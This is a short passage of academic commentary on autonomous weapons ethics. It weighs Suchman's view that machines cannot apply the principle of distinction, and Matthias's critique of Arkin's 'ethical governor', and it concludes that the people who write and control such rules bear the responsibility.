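Suchman considers the problem of distinction unsolvable. Her argument succeeds against a rule checker working alone, because no formula in the prototype determines when its own terms apply. But it doesn't show that a learned system could never apply "civilian" as well as people do. The limit is firmer where competent lawyers disagree, because an armed force then can't demonstrate that the machine is right. It can only choose whose judgement the machine should follow and take responsibility for that choice.

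Matthias misreads the governor in his point about conscience if it is only meant to enforce rules that people have chosen, although Arkin invited the misreading by calling it an artificial "conscience". Matthias's point about conflicting interests is sound and has little to do with software, because even a governor with perfect information would protect civilians only as well as allowed by the people who write its rules and control it.
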